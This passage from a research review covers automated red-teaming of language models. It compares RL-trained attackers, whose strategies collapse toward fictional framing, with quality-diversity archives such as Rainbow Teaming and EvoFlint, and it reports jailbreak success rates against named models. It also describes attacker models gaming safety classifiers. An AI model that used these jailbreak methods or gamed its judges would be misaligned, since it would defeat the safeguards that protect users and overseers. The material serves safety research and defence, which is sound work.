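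The attackers also tended, especially in longer conversations, to answer the harmful request themselves instead of getting the defender to do it. AdvGRPO sets the message reward to zero when a message contains headings, numbered lists or code blocks typical of such an answer. This guard is limited because the attack reward, which counts twice as much, stays in place. GRPO also compares attempts only within a group, so the zero has no effect if every message in the group gets it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not train an attacker without these guards, so it is unclear how much drift the guards prevent.

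Training raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on held-out objectives from 23.3 to 79.1 percent, with a single message per attempt. But the attacker had settled on a few framings. In the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues print, it almost always presents the request as part of a work of fiction. The guards keep an attacker on its objective but do nothing to keep its attacks varied. These examples come from attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, so the narrowing happened without a defender that adapted.

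### Two remedies that acted on words

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety by keeping the attacker's token-level entropy high. This entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

An attacker can have high token-level entropy with only one strategy. For example, an attacker with one strategy might write 50 words, picking each at random from two synonyms. Its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, at every word. A second attacker might choose evenly among twelve strategies with its first word, then complete a fixed 50-word text for the chosen strategy. Its entropy is ln 12, or 2.48, at the first word and zero afterwards, so its average per word is 0.05, about a fourteenth of the first attacker's.

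The first remedy came from PISmith, one of the attackers that He and colleagues later found to be narrow. PISmith gives a bonus for entropy whenever average entropy drops below a set level. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied this bonus only to the first five tokens, where they expected the attacker to commit to a strategy, which should have avoided the worst of the problem in the example. The bonus was hard to tune. A maximum strength of 0.1 kept entropy moderate, while 0.15 made entropy explode and turned the attacks into incoherent text.

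The second remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), comes from *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). It estimates whether training on each token will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups so that their effects cancel, rather than adding a bonus. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers for 200 steps, varying only the remedy, and had each write eight attacks per objective.

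| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token-level entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean distance between attacks on one objective | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased both measures of diversity but lowered success by about ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the added variety was mostly superficial. The attacker had swapped the novel for other settings, such as a documentary or a training course, but still disguised every request as part of a harmless creative or professional project. OPEFO left success and mean distance unchanged. It never rescaled the tokens by more than about 12 percent, because token-level entropy was already close to balance even though the run's strategies had collapsed.

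Bullwinkel et al. conclude that the collapse happens at the level of strategy, and that a remedy has to measure variety at that level. He et al. reached the same conclusion by studying prompt injection.

### The defender's gap

The defender that trained with the 14-billion-parameter attacker failed much less often on most tests. Its failure rate fell from 18.8 to 4.7 percent on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 23.7 to 1.7 percent on WildGuardTest. The relative improvement was much smaller on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had circulated online, where the rate fell from 39.3 to 24.0 percent. A defender from a rival method, AdvGame, failed on 10.3 percent of the DAN prompts.

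Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender did poorly against these unfamiliar attacks because the attacker it trained against produced so few kinds. This is plausible, and the gap looks stable, since three further runs of the full method averaged 22.9 percent on DAN. But AdvGame also uses a different training algorithm, and the comparison doesn't measure how varied AdvGame's attacks were. A direct test would train two defenders in the same way, one against a narrow attacker and the other against a varied one.

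### Attack diversity retention

Tava set out to reproduce the collapse with open models and a reward for success alone. The experiment measured it with attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of the untrained attacker's variety that remains after training:

$$\text{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

Here d_b is the mean cosine distance between the embeddings of the valid attacks on objective b. A valid attack has between 20 and 1,499 characters and does not open with a refusal. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 objectives that Tava had kept out of training. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means the spread has fallen by a quarter.

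ADR compares only attacks on the same objective, so the attacker can't raise it by changing the subject. But it isn't very sensitive to strategy. In the embeddings that Song and colleagues tested, attacks with the same request were only 19 to 29 percent closer together when they also shared a strategy. If Tava's attacks behaved similarly, going from all different strategies to a single one would lower ADR to roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A value below that range would mean that the attacks had also grown alike in other ways.

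Tava's attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and its defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 objectives. After every second attacker update, the defender trained on pairs of answers in which a refusal was preferred to a harmful reply. Tava ran this three times, with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates per run.

In the final checks, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The first attack on an objective succeeded 85, 58 and 77 percent of the time, up from 4 percent or less. Near-duplicates had grown from at most 4.5 percent of attacks to between 13 and 21 percent, so most attacks were still distinguishable texts.

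Two of the three runs became more diverse at first. ADR reached 1.41 after the first update in one run and 1.66 after the second update in another, while the third stayed close to 1. Tava does not explain the rise. The first few updates were erratic, and the runs differed from one another about ten times as much then as over the last four updates. After a third of its training, the first run had an ADR of 1.08, so stopping it there would have shown no collapse.

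The runs also ended with similar ADRs but different strategies. By the end, fictional and hypothetical framing dominated the first run's successes but made up only 32 percent of the third run's, where three other styles each made up 17 to 30 percent. Judged by a count of styles, the third attacker would have seemed much more varied than the first.

Tava ended training after seeing that all three runs had dropped clearly below 0.75, the threshold for a reduction in diversity. Choosing the stopping point this way makes the final figures look slightly more certain than they are, although the decline had been visible for many updates.

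### Freezing the defender

In these runs both models were changing at once, so either could have caused the decline. In a second study, Tava trained three new attackers from the same starting point. The first faced a defender that learned as before, the second faced a defender that never changed, and the third trained at half the learning rate against a defender that learned.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
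|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

(Tava measured success against the untrained defender in all three cases, so that the figures are comparable.)

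The attacker facing a frozen defender narrowed about six iterations earlier than the one facing a learning defender, and by iteration 24 both had narrowed to nearly the same degree. The learning defender therefore delayed the narrowing in this experiment. If the defender had caused the narrowing by blocking attacks, freezing it should have preserved diversity.

The half-rate attacker kept nearly all its diversity at iteration 12, but it had also learned much less by then, so it makes more sense to compare the attackers at equal success rates. Between 40 and 50 percent success, average ADR was 0.93 for the co-trained attacker, 0.75 for the half-rate attacker and 0.68 for the attacker with the frozen defender, though each average rests on only a few measurements. In that range, the slower-learning attacker therefore kept no more diversity than the co-trained one. Above 70 percent success, the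 co-trained attacker averaged 0.55 and the frozen-defender attacker 0.51.

Tava ran each version once, and chance differences between runs can be large. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings until the first defender update, but by then their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The frozen-defender run also had two very large early updates, which may have made it start narrowing sooner. Even so, its result at iteration 12 was well outside the range of 0.70 to 0.89 for Tava's four runs with a learning defender at that iteration. The delay is therefore probably real, but its length could easily differ in another run.

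Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, also compared training against a fixed defender with self-play, in which one model plays both roles. With the fixed defender, 86.3 percent of the attacks ended up using the same tactic from a list of 35. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30 percent, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the fixed defender. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm other than GRPO, so the collapse isn't specific to GRPO.

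The attacker with the fixed defender also drifted. It had to rewrite requests while keeping harmful ones harmful and harmless ones harmless, but it became much less faithful even though each lapse reduced its reward. It also turned requests on many subjects into variants of a disinformation campaign, which was both diversity collapse and objective drift. The faithfulness check would have missed this change of subject, because a harmful request about disinformation is still harmful. The check in AdvGRPO compares each message with the specific objective, so it should do better here.

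Liu and colleagues found that diversity stayed high throughout self-play, whereas Tava found that training the defender only delayed the narrowing. One likely reason is that Tava's defender learned too little to make the attacker change attacks that already worked. Each defender update took about 12 small steps. By round 8 the defender fitted its training pairs perfectly, but at the end of the run, attacks on the training objectives still succeeded 57 to 65 percent of the time, about as often as against the frozen defender.

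The results of OpenAI's much larger experiments fall in between. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers were more likely to collapse when only the attacker was learning. Self-play against a single defender also often ended with a narrow class of attacks. Variety improved when the attacker faced many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. They trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for one defender did not always work on the others. Since none of the nine was learning, differences between defenders may matter as much for variety as adaptation does. These experiments were preliminary, and Wallace and colleagues give no diversity scores for them.

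### From one round's winners to the next round's attacks

If narrowing can happen without a defender, something else in the loop must cause it. Tava's records suggest that the cause lies between the judge's scoring and the next round of attacks.

In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set of valid attacks on the same objectives. In the three new runs, the average distance between successful attacks was 0.70 to 0.93 times the average distance between all valid attacks, starting with the first iteration. An attacker that learns to imitate its successful attacks is therefore learning from a less varied set than the one it wrote.

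Attacks that resembled an earlier winner succeeded more often, by nearly the same margin in all three runs. Over iterations 2 to 12, attacks whose nearest neighbour on the same objective in the previous round had been a winner succeeded more often than the others by 13.3 percentage points in the co-trained run, 13.5 in the frozen-defender run and 13.8 in the half-rate run. The margin was about the same just after a defender update as between updates, so the defender was not removing it.

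The source of the advantage is less clear. Some attacks may exploit a real weakness in the defender, or the attacker may carry out a practised attack more competently. The advantage could also come from errors in judging, because a single classifier decided whether each attack succeeded and no person or second classifier checked its decisions. If the classifier too readily counts answers to one style of attack as successes, the attacker would converge on that style, and some of the collapse would be proxy gaming.

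Tava tracked the spread of one pattern by measuring the share of attacks that began with the most common four-word opening. In the co-trained run, the most common opening accounted for 7 to 16 percent of attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and for 83 to 88 percent over the last four iterations. Its share reached 80 to 92 percent with the frozen defender and 62 to 77 percent at half the learning rate. Late in the co-trained run, attacks with other openings still succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for attacks with the most common one.

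The GRPO formula helps explain how such a modest lead could nearly eliminate attacks that worked half the time. As a rough check, we can treat all the attacks in a round as one group and put the co-trained run's success rates into the formula, with the opening's share set at 10 percent early on and 85 percent later.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks with the common opening | 10% | 85% |
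| Success with it / without it | 35% / 21% | 62% / 52% |
| Mean success of the group | 22.4% | 60.5% |
| Average advantage with it | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| Average advantage without it | −0.03 | −0.17 |

At first, training strongly reinforces the common opening and hardly affects the alternatives. Once most attacks share the opening, they determine the group's mean, so their own scores are close to it. The alternatives then fall below the mean, and training makes them less likely. Tava recorded much the same pattern. Attacks with the opening had average advantages between +0.07 and +0.28 over iterations 9 to 14, and close to zero from iteration 17. The alternatives had average advantages between −0.12 and −0.18 over iterations 17 to 21. An attack that succeeds 52 percent of the time would have been the best in its group early in the run, but late in the run GRPO lowers its probability.

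Tava did not measure how an update changed the probability of any fixed attack, so the evidence linking advantage to the attacker's behavior in the next round is only correlational. For broad families of strategy, even the correlation is doubtful. In the first study's runs, a family's excess share among winners was barely correlated with whether the attacker used it more in the next round (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). In the three new runs, the correlations were 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of families became more balanced even as attacks within each family grew more alike, which suggests that the attacker was converging on something more specific than a family.

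Tava also cites a theory that links entropy loss in training to the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations of this kind in practice, possibly because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than those commonly used. The theory therefore adds little support here.

Unlucky sampling and oversized updates are easier to dismiss as causes of the narrowing. For each update, Tava's program drew at most 512 attacks at random from well over a thousand candidates, and the selected attacks were as diverse as the full set, to within 2 percent. The half-rate run had only small updates and still lost 30 percent of its diversity.

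### How much of the fall is real

ADR can fall without a loss of strategies, for example because attacks get longer. In the three new runs, the average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final ADRs rose from 0.552, 0.519 and 0.705 to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84. This adjustment removes roughly half of the decline for the half-rate attacker. It is imprecise, because most late attacks fall into the longest of the three length bands, which has no upper limit.

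A measure based on wording did not fall. For pairs of attacks, Tava computed the share of their three-word sequences that appear in only one of the two. This distance averaged 0.95 in the first iteration and stayed within 4 percent of that value in every run. This is compatible with the collapse, because the measure started near its maximum of 1 and can barely register a shared opening. Two 60-word attacks contain 58 three-word sequences each. If they share only their first four words, they have two sequences in common out of 114, and the distance is 0.98. The result does rule out that the attacker was writing the same text over and over.

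All the ADR figures depend on one embedding model, and Tava did not repeat the measurement with another. The spread of the opening phrase is useful evidence because it can be measured by counting words, without embeddings. It shows that the attacker was converging on a pattern. Tava did not collect the human labels needed to judge how many different strategies began with the same four words.

The distances between attacks suggest that the attacker still told its objectives apart while applying the same approach to them, which is some reassurance about drift. An attacker that had lost track of its objectives would write similar attacks for all of them. Attacks on different objectives did move closer together during training, but attacks on the same objective did so even more. Attacks on different objectives were 10 percent further apart than attacks on the same one before training, and 15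 to 25 percent further apart by the end.

### Changing the reward

Tava concludes that changes to the defender or the learning rate mostly affect when an attacker narrows, and that preventing the narrowing probably requires a different reward. None of Tava's runs tested this, since they all rewarded success alone. An obvious experiment is to add a reward for differences between attacks and check whether ADR rises at the same level of success.

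In mathematics, Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to give more weight to correct answers that the model rarely produces. Their models solved up to 10 percentage points more of the problems in one competition when given 64 attempts, and remained competitive when given only one. Song and colleagues trained an attacker using GRPO with their strategy-based diversity rewards. It succeeded on 98.8 percent of objectives within ten tries, and its attacks were 2.1 times as diverse as those of an earlier attacker with comparable success.

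These results show that an attacker trained with GRPO can keep its attacks varied and still succeed almost as often. They are weaker evidence about what causes the narrowing, because a strong enough reward for variety would counteract narrowing from almost any cause.

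## Rainbow Teaming and archives of diverse attacks

A reward for variety has to be strong enough to offset the tendency to converge on the most successful attack. An archive removes much of that tendency, because attacks compete only with others in the same category. In Tava's co-trained run, one common opening displaced others that worked almost as well. An archive with a separate place for each opening would have kept those others.

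Most archives of attacks use MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

### How MAP-Elites works

The designer first chooses descriptors, the features in which solutions should differ, and divides each into categories. Every combination of categories is a cell, and each cell holds at most one solution, called its elite. The search then repeats the same steps:

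1. Pick a parent at random from the archive.
2. Mutate it to make a new candidate.
3. Score the candidate and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current elite, which it replaces.

If d(x) is the cell of candidate x and f(x) its score, cell z ends up holding the best candidate of its kind that the search has tried:

$$A(z)=\arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

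Suppose a tester is again looking for arithmetic problems that a faulty calculator gets wrong. The score is the size of the error as a percentage of the correct answer. One descriptor is the operation (addition, multiplication or division) and the other is whether the problem contains a negative number, so the grid has six cells. The archive starts with −7 ÷ 2, for which the calculator displays −4 instead of −3.5, an error of 14 percent.

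- **Update 1.** The search changes −7 ÷ 2 to −3 ÷ 2. The calculator displays −2 instead of −1.5, an error of 33 percent. The new sum belongs to the same cell and replaces the old one.
- **Update 2.** The search changes −3 ÷ 2 to −3 × 2. The calculator correctly displays −6, so the score is zero, but the cell is empty and the sum goes in.
- **Update 3.** The search changes −3 × 2 to 3,000 × 2,000. The calculator drops a zero and displays 600,000, an error of 90 percent. This cell is also empty, so the sum goes in.
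- **Update 4.** The search changes −3 ÷ 2 to −9 ÷ 2. The calculator displays −5 instead of −4.5, an error of 11 percent. The elite in that cell has 33 percent, so the search discards the new sum.

| | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative number | empty | 3,000 × 2,000 (90%) | empty |
| A negative number | empty | −3 × 2 (0%) | −3 ÷ 2 (33%) |

A search for a single overall winner would have kept the multiplication error and lost the division error. The archive kept both, along with −3 × 2, which exposed no error but led to a problem that did. Researchers call such a solution a stepping stone. Three of the six cells are full, but only two contain errors, so the share of filled cells is not a success rate.

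Random mutations make MAP-Elites slow when there are many ways to change a solution. It works best in small search spaces, according to *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023). Random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, so searches over text use a language model to rewrite it, although the model brings its own biases. Researchers have also combined MAP-Elites with a language model to evolve programs that fight each other in the game Core War.

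### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Their main archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, and ten attack styles, such as slang, role play and misspellings.

Rainbow Teaming chooses the destination cell before generating an attack, whereas the calculator search made a sum and then worked out which cell it belonged in. It favours cells whose current attack is weak. At the published setting, a cell with a score of 0.2 is chosen about a thousand times as often as one with 0.9. Llama 2 70B then rewrites a randomly chosen parent prompt twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style. Choosing the cell in advance stops the model from neglecting whole categories, and it means no classifier has to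 label each prompt.

A filter discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's, which happens about 24 percent of the time. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced, viewing the pair in both orders. The cell then stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged as successful about 92 percent of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent of those for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the 100 prompts left in each archive, so the tens of thousands of rejected attempts don't lower them.

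To test the value of stepping stones, Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both found fewer successful attacks than the full method. They also searched for trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. The full method filled 97 percent of the cells, compared with 90 percent for writing from scratch. The full method's questions also repeated each other less, with a Self-BLEU of 0.50 compared with 0.60.

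Samvelyan and colleagues then tested Rainbow Teaming on 100 specific harmful requests and compared it with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack on one objective. Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts, of which 66 succeeded, covering 41 of the requests, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. PAIR produced 2,000 prompts, of which 14 succeeded, covering 11 requests. Rainbow Teaming's prompts also had a lower Self-BLEU score (0.51 against 0.74), meaning their wording was more varied.

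### One attack in a hundred cells

This variety depended on the similarity filter as well as the grid. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The text also compressed about twice as well, another sign of repetition. All 100 cells could still be full, but the search was filling them with near-copies of a few very effective prompts.

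This can happen because the categories overlap. A role-play prompt can also contain slang, and an effective prompt may need only a few word changes to fit another cell. The filter blocks new prompts that closely copy their parent, but it doesn't compare them with the rest of the archive. It also compares only wording, so a strategy could still spread through the grid in different words.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested replacing the judge's comparisons with a score, Llama Guard's probability that the answer was unsafe. The resulting archive did better than the default version's according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests proxy gaming. Many prompts reached the maximum score of 1, after which nothing could replace them and the archive mostly stopped changing. The default version kept improving because comparisons have no maximum.

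### Training on the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. On the 300 prompts in the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point. Developers later used Rainbow Teaming to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

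The 0.3 percent comes from a held-out test, but the test was easy because its prompts came from the same search against the same model as the training prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran a new search against the retrained model, 39 percent of the prompts in the final archive succeeded, which is still a large improvement on 92 percent. The training data had included about twelve examples from every cell, yet the new search found weaknesses in many cells, so training on every category in a grid does not necessarily make a model safe in all of them.

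### More than one attack per cell

A standard archive holds at most one attack per cell and replaces it when a better one arrives. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt whose answer has an estimated probability above 0.6 of being unsafe. Against Ministral-8B, this produced an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100. To compare success rates fairly, Dang et al. also tested a version that reports only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. On one set of starting prompts, 95.55 percent of this version's attacks on Ministral succeeded, compared with 54.36 percent for Rainbow Teaming. On HarmBench, RainbowPlus averaged an 81.1 percent success rate across 12 target models, 3.9 points above the best earlier method.

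Dang and colleagues describe the larger collection as comparable in variety to Rainbow Teaming's, at about 0.84 on a scale based on Self-BLEU, where 1 means no shared wording. They measured this on the version with one prompt per cell, because Self-BLEU takes a lot of computation for thousands of texts, so the figure doesn't show whether the 10,418 prompts are varied. Their rule for adding a prompt doesn't compare it with those already in the cell, so a cell could easily fill with variants of one attack.

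RainbowPlus also returns to the kind of scoring that led to proxy gaming in Samvelyan and colleagues' test. Its search uses a small version of Llama Guard 3, and a larger version of the same classifier measures the final success rate in the comparison with Rainbow Teaming. The two versions may make the same mistakes, in which case some of RainbowPlus's measured advantage isn't real.

### Searching over strategies

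Rainbow Teaming gives the rewriting model a cell's label as an instruction, but the model may not follow it, so a prompt may not match its label. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) avoids this problem by evolving descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description names one of six strategies and one of six ways of encoding the message. A program then turns the description into a prompt, which makes the label correct by construction. However, the search can only use strategies that someone has already listed.

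With six ranges of prompt length as a third descriptor, the grid had 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Mitra takes this to mean that the search had explored the space sufficiently. But some of the empty cells may have been impossible to fill, because every prompt carried the same placeholder request, so a given strategy and encoding would tend to produce prompts of similar length.

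The archive was least useful against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers all received the same middling score of 0.4. Because no candidate scored higher than any other, the search could not improve, just as GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attacks that all receive the same reward.

### EvoFlint: novelty within each cell

Fixed lists of styles suit conversations even less well than single prompts, because an attack can change its approach over several messages. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) evolves plans for whole conversations. Its archive has one cell for each of six risk categories and no list of styles. It keeps up to 15 plans per cell, selected by novelty search with local competition, an older quality-diversity method.

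Novelty here is a plan's average embedding distance from its nearest neighbours in the cell. Local competition ranks the plan against those same neighbours by its success rate and the severity of the worst answer it obtained. The cell rejects a new plan if an existing one is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

Suppose a cell holds an unusual plan that succeeds 30 percent of the time, is 0.6 away from its neighbours on average and outperforms them all. A new plan succeeds 90 percent of the time and also outperforms its neighbours, but is only 0.1 away from them. Both have the best local rank, but the unusual plan is more novel, so it stays in the cell and the new one is discarded. This rule keeps out near-copies, but it sometimes also excludes a real improvement to a good attack.

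Qiao and colleagues tested the final plans on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming, the best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 44.0% |

The archive also showed where each target was weak, which a single success rate would have hidden. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the plans succeeded on 91 percent of cybercrime requests but on none of the chemical and biological ones.

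Qiao and colleagues attribute EvoFlint's advantage to the archive, which lets a plan that worked on one request be reused on others. But they did not test the system without the archive, and the advantage could also come from EvoFlint's shared memory of what has worked or its mutations based on full transcripts. They also do not report a diversity score. The archive for GPT-4o held 39 plans with very different names and settings, but plans with different settings can still use the same underlying approach, as Bullwinkel and colleagues saw with their attackers.

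(*T-MAP*, also from 2026, takes the opposite course and keeps the grid of risks and styles for attacks on agents that use tools.)

### Speciation: categories that form during the search

A search can also work without fixed categories. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, group similar prompts into species as the search produces them, and usually choose parents from within these species. They compared two measures of similarity, the distance between embeddings and a language model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other.

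They also compared two ways of forming species. In leader-follower grouping, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best member. In density-based grouping, it can join by being close to other members, so a species can grow as a chain. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three may end up in the same species even though A and C are about different subjects.

On a collection of 3,139 prompts, the density-based method with embeddings formed 167 species, and 1.7 percent of their members were off topic. With the implication measure, it formed ten species, one of which held 96 percent of the assigned prompts, and 80.6 percent of members were off topic. The similarity measure therefore largely determined what counted as a kind of attack.

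Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. The table gives medians.

| Similarity measure and grouping | Species at the end | Mean score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, density-based | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader-follower | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, density-based | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | 0.60 |

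The density-based searches scored highest, but the runs varied so much that their lead over leader-follower grouping could be due to chance. The number of species is a poor indicator of attack quality, since searches with 55 species and with two reached the same score. It is also a poor indicator of variety, since the 50 best prompts became more alike in every configuration and having more species did not consistently slow this.

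The species did affect which topics survived. Among the highest-scoring results, the density-based search with embeddings had 21 species on 20 topics. The corresponding search with the implication measure had 70 high-scoring prompts outside any species. These covered only seven topics, and 34 came from a single starting prompt. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, species, diversity and topic coverage together.

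### What a full archive guarantees

If the labels are correct, MAP-Elites guarantees that its elites differ in the chosen descriptors, but they may still be alike in features that the designer left out. For example, *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) uses language models to improve programs and keeps the results in an archive with 50 cells based on features such as code length and the number of loops. One of its test problems is to order database transactions to reduce conflicts between them.

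Tanveer compared the full method with a version that had weaker descriptors and one without a varied set of starting programs, running each three times. In all nine runs, every program in the final archive belonged to one family, greedy algorithms that avoid conflicts. A greedy algorithm builds its answer step by step, taking the best-looking option each time. Writing such a program with more loops puts it in a different cell of the archive without changing its basic approach.

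This isn't necessarily a failure, because other families may be worse at this problem. The final scores with the full and weaker descriptors were almost the same, at 68.3 and 68.0. But counting only the filled cells would have overestimated how many different ideas the search found.

On a second problem, choosing when to run jobs on cheap computers that may become unavailable, the archives held several families. Here the weaker descriptors lowered the score from 50.2 to 45.2. Tanveer concludes that strong descriptors help when a search needs to keep several families alive. The family counts support this only weakly. By the formula for effective number, they come to 3.3 families for the full method and 3.1 with weaker descriptors. The version without varied starting programs had the most, 4.1, and the lowest score, 42.3. (The families come from an automatic grouping into exactly five clusters,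 so small differences mean little.)

Coverage is also a poor measure of how severe the worst remaining attack is. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show this on an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew how severe every weakness was. They ran MAP-Elites and, at several points, calculated what would remain if every cell found so far were repaired. The worst remaining weakness was still 95 percent as severe as the worst at the start when 82 percent of cells were covered, and 62 percent as severe when 96 percent were covered.

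They also prove that coverage alone cannot limit the worst case, because a single uncovered cell may be the most severe. Coverage does limit the average: if 96 of 100 cells have no weakness left and severity runs from 0 to 1, the average severity is at most 0.04, but the worst cell may still be at 1.

A limit on the worst case needs a measure of distance between attacks:

$$\text{worst remaining severity}\;\le\;\varepsilon+L\,r$$

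Here ε is the highest severity among the attacks tested after the repair, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. A grid of categories does not determine r or L. Two prompts in the same cell can be far apart, and a new type of attack may not fit any cell.

Shihab and Afrin also retrained a real model that grades the steps of mathematical solutions, using attacks from an archive. The share of attacks that fooled it fell from 14.8 percent to between 3.7 and 7.4 percent. They attribute the improvement to the training on attacks itself, not to the archive's diversity. This weakens the case for archives as a source of training data, although attacks on a mathematics grader are a rather special case.

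### Whether an assigned cell prevents drift

The grid in Rainbow Teaming also partly limits objective drift, because every attempt has an assigned risk category. However, the judge that decides which prompt stays receives the two answers but not the category, so a prompt assigned to fraud could win its cell with a very harmful answer about weapons.

The final archives suggest that this didn't happen often. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the assigned category, and 95 percent of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B met that standard. GPT-4 counted any unsafe answer as a success and gave a rate of 92 percent. But nobody measured how well Llama Guard distinguishes the categories or whether the prompts kept to their assigned styles.

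An assigned cell limits drift between categories, but the attacker can still move towards easier requests within one. When Samvelyan and colleagues assigned specific requests instead, Llama Guard accepted only 66 of the 1,000 prompts, and a second classifier accepted eight. The search had fewer attempts per request than it normally has per cell, so the drop from over 90 percent overstates the difference. Still, much of the method's usual success probably comes from being free to choose any harmful request within a category.

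A badly designed score can encourage drift. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an archive to compare four generations of Google's Gemma models. The judge gave 1 to a harmful and relevant answer, 0.7 to a harmful but off-target one, and 0.3 to a relevant but harmless one. An attack that drifted from its objective could therefore replace one that stayed on it but drew a harmless answer. AdvGRPO's reward for a harmful but off-target answer would be close to zero. Mitra counted any score of 0.7 or more as a success and doesn't report how many successes were off target.

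### When the judge or the label is wrong

MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring attack in each cell, so it also keeps attacks that the judge overrated. In a grid of 100 cells, a run of 2,000 iterations with 16 prompts each tests about 240 prompts per cell if the filter discards a quarter of them. If no attack in a cell works, but the judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of failures and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91 percent. If that false success has the maximum score, no later attack can replace it. Rainbow Teaming compares answers instead, which at least gives every later candidate a chance to replace it.

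Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity archives contained such errors. The automatic judge counted every prompt as successful against all four targets, while human experts counted 80 to 94 percent as successful.

The first version of Mitra's Gemma study had a larger error, because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even though many of those answers were harmless. The corrected version also requires the judge to label the answer harmful, which lowered the success rate against Gemma 3 from 68.7 to 33.7 percent. The correction mattered even more for attacks transferred from one model generation to another. Between 14 and 52 percent of these avoided a refusal, but only 1.4 to 7.9 percent produced a harmful answer. Even the corrected figures are uncertain, since a larger judge model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful labels that Mitra checked.

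Wrong labels can also make an archive lose variety while it still appears full. If the rewriting model ignores an instruction to use slang and writes another role-play prompt, the archive records that prompt as a successful slang attack. The prompt may then replace a real slang attack that is slightly weaker.

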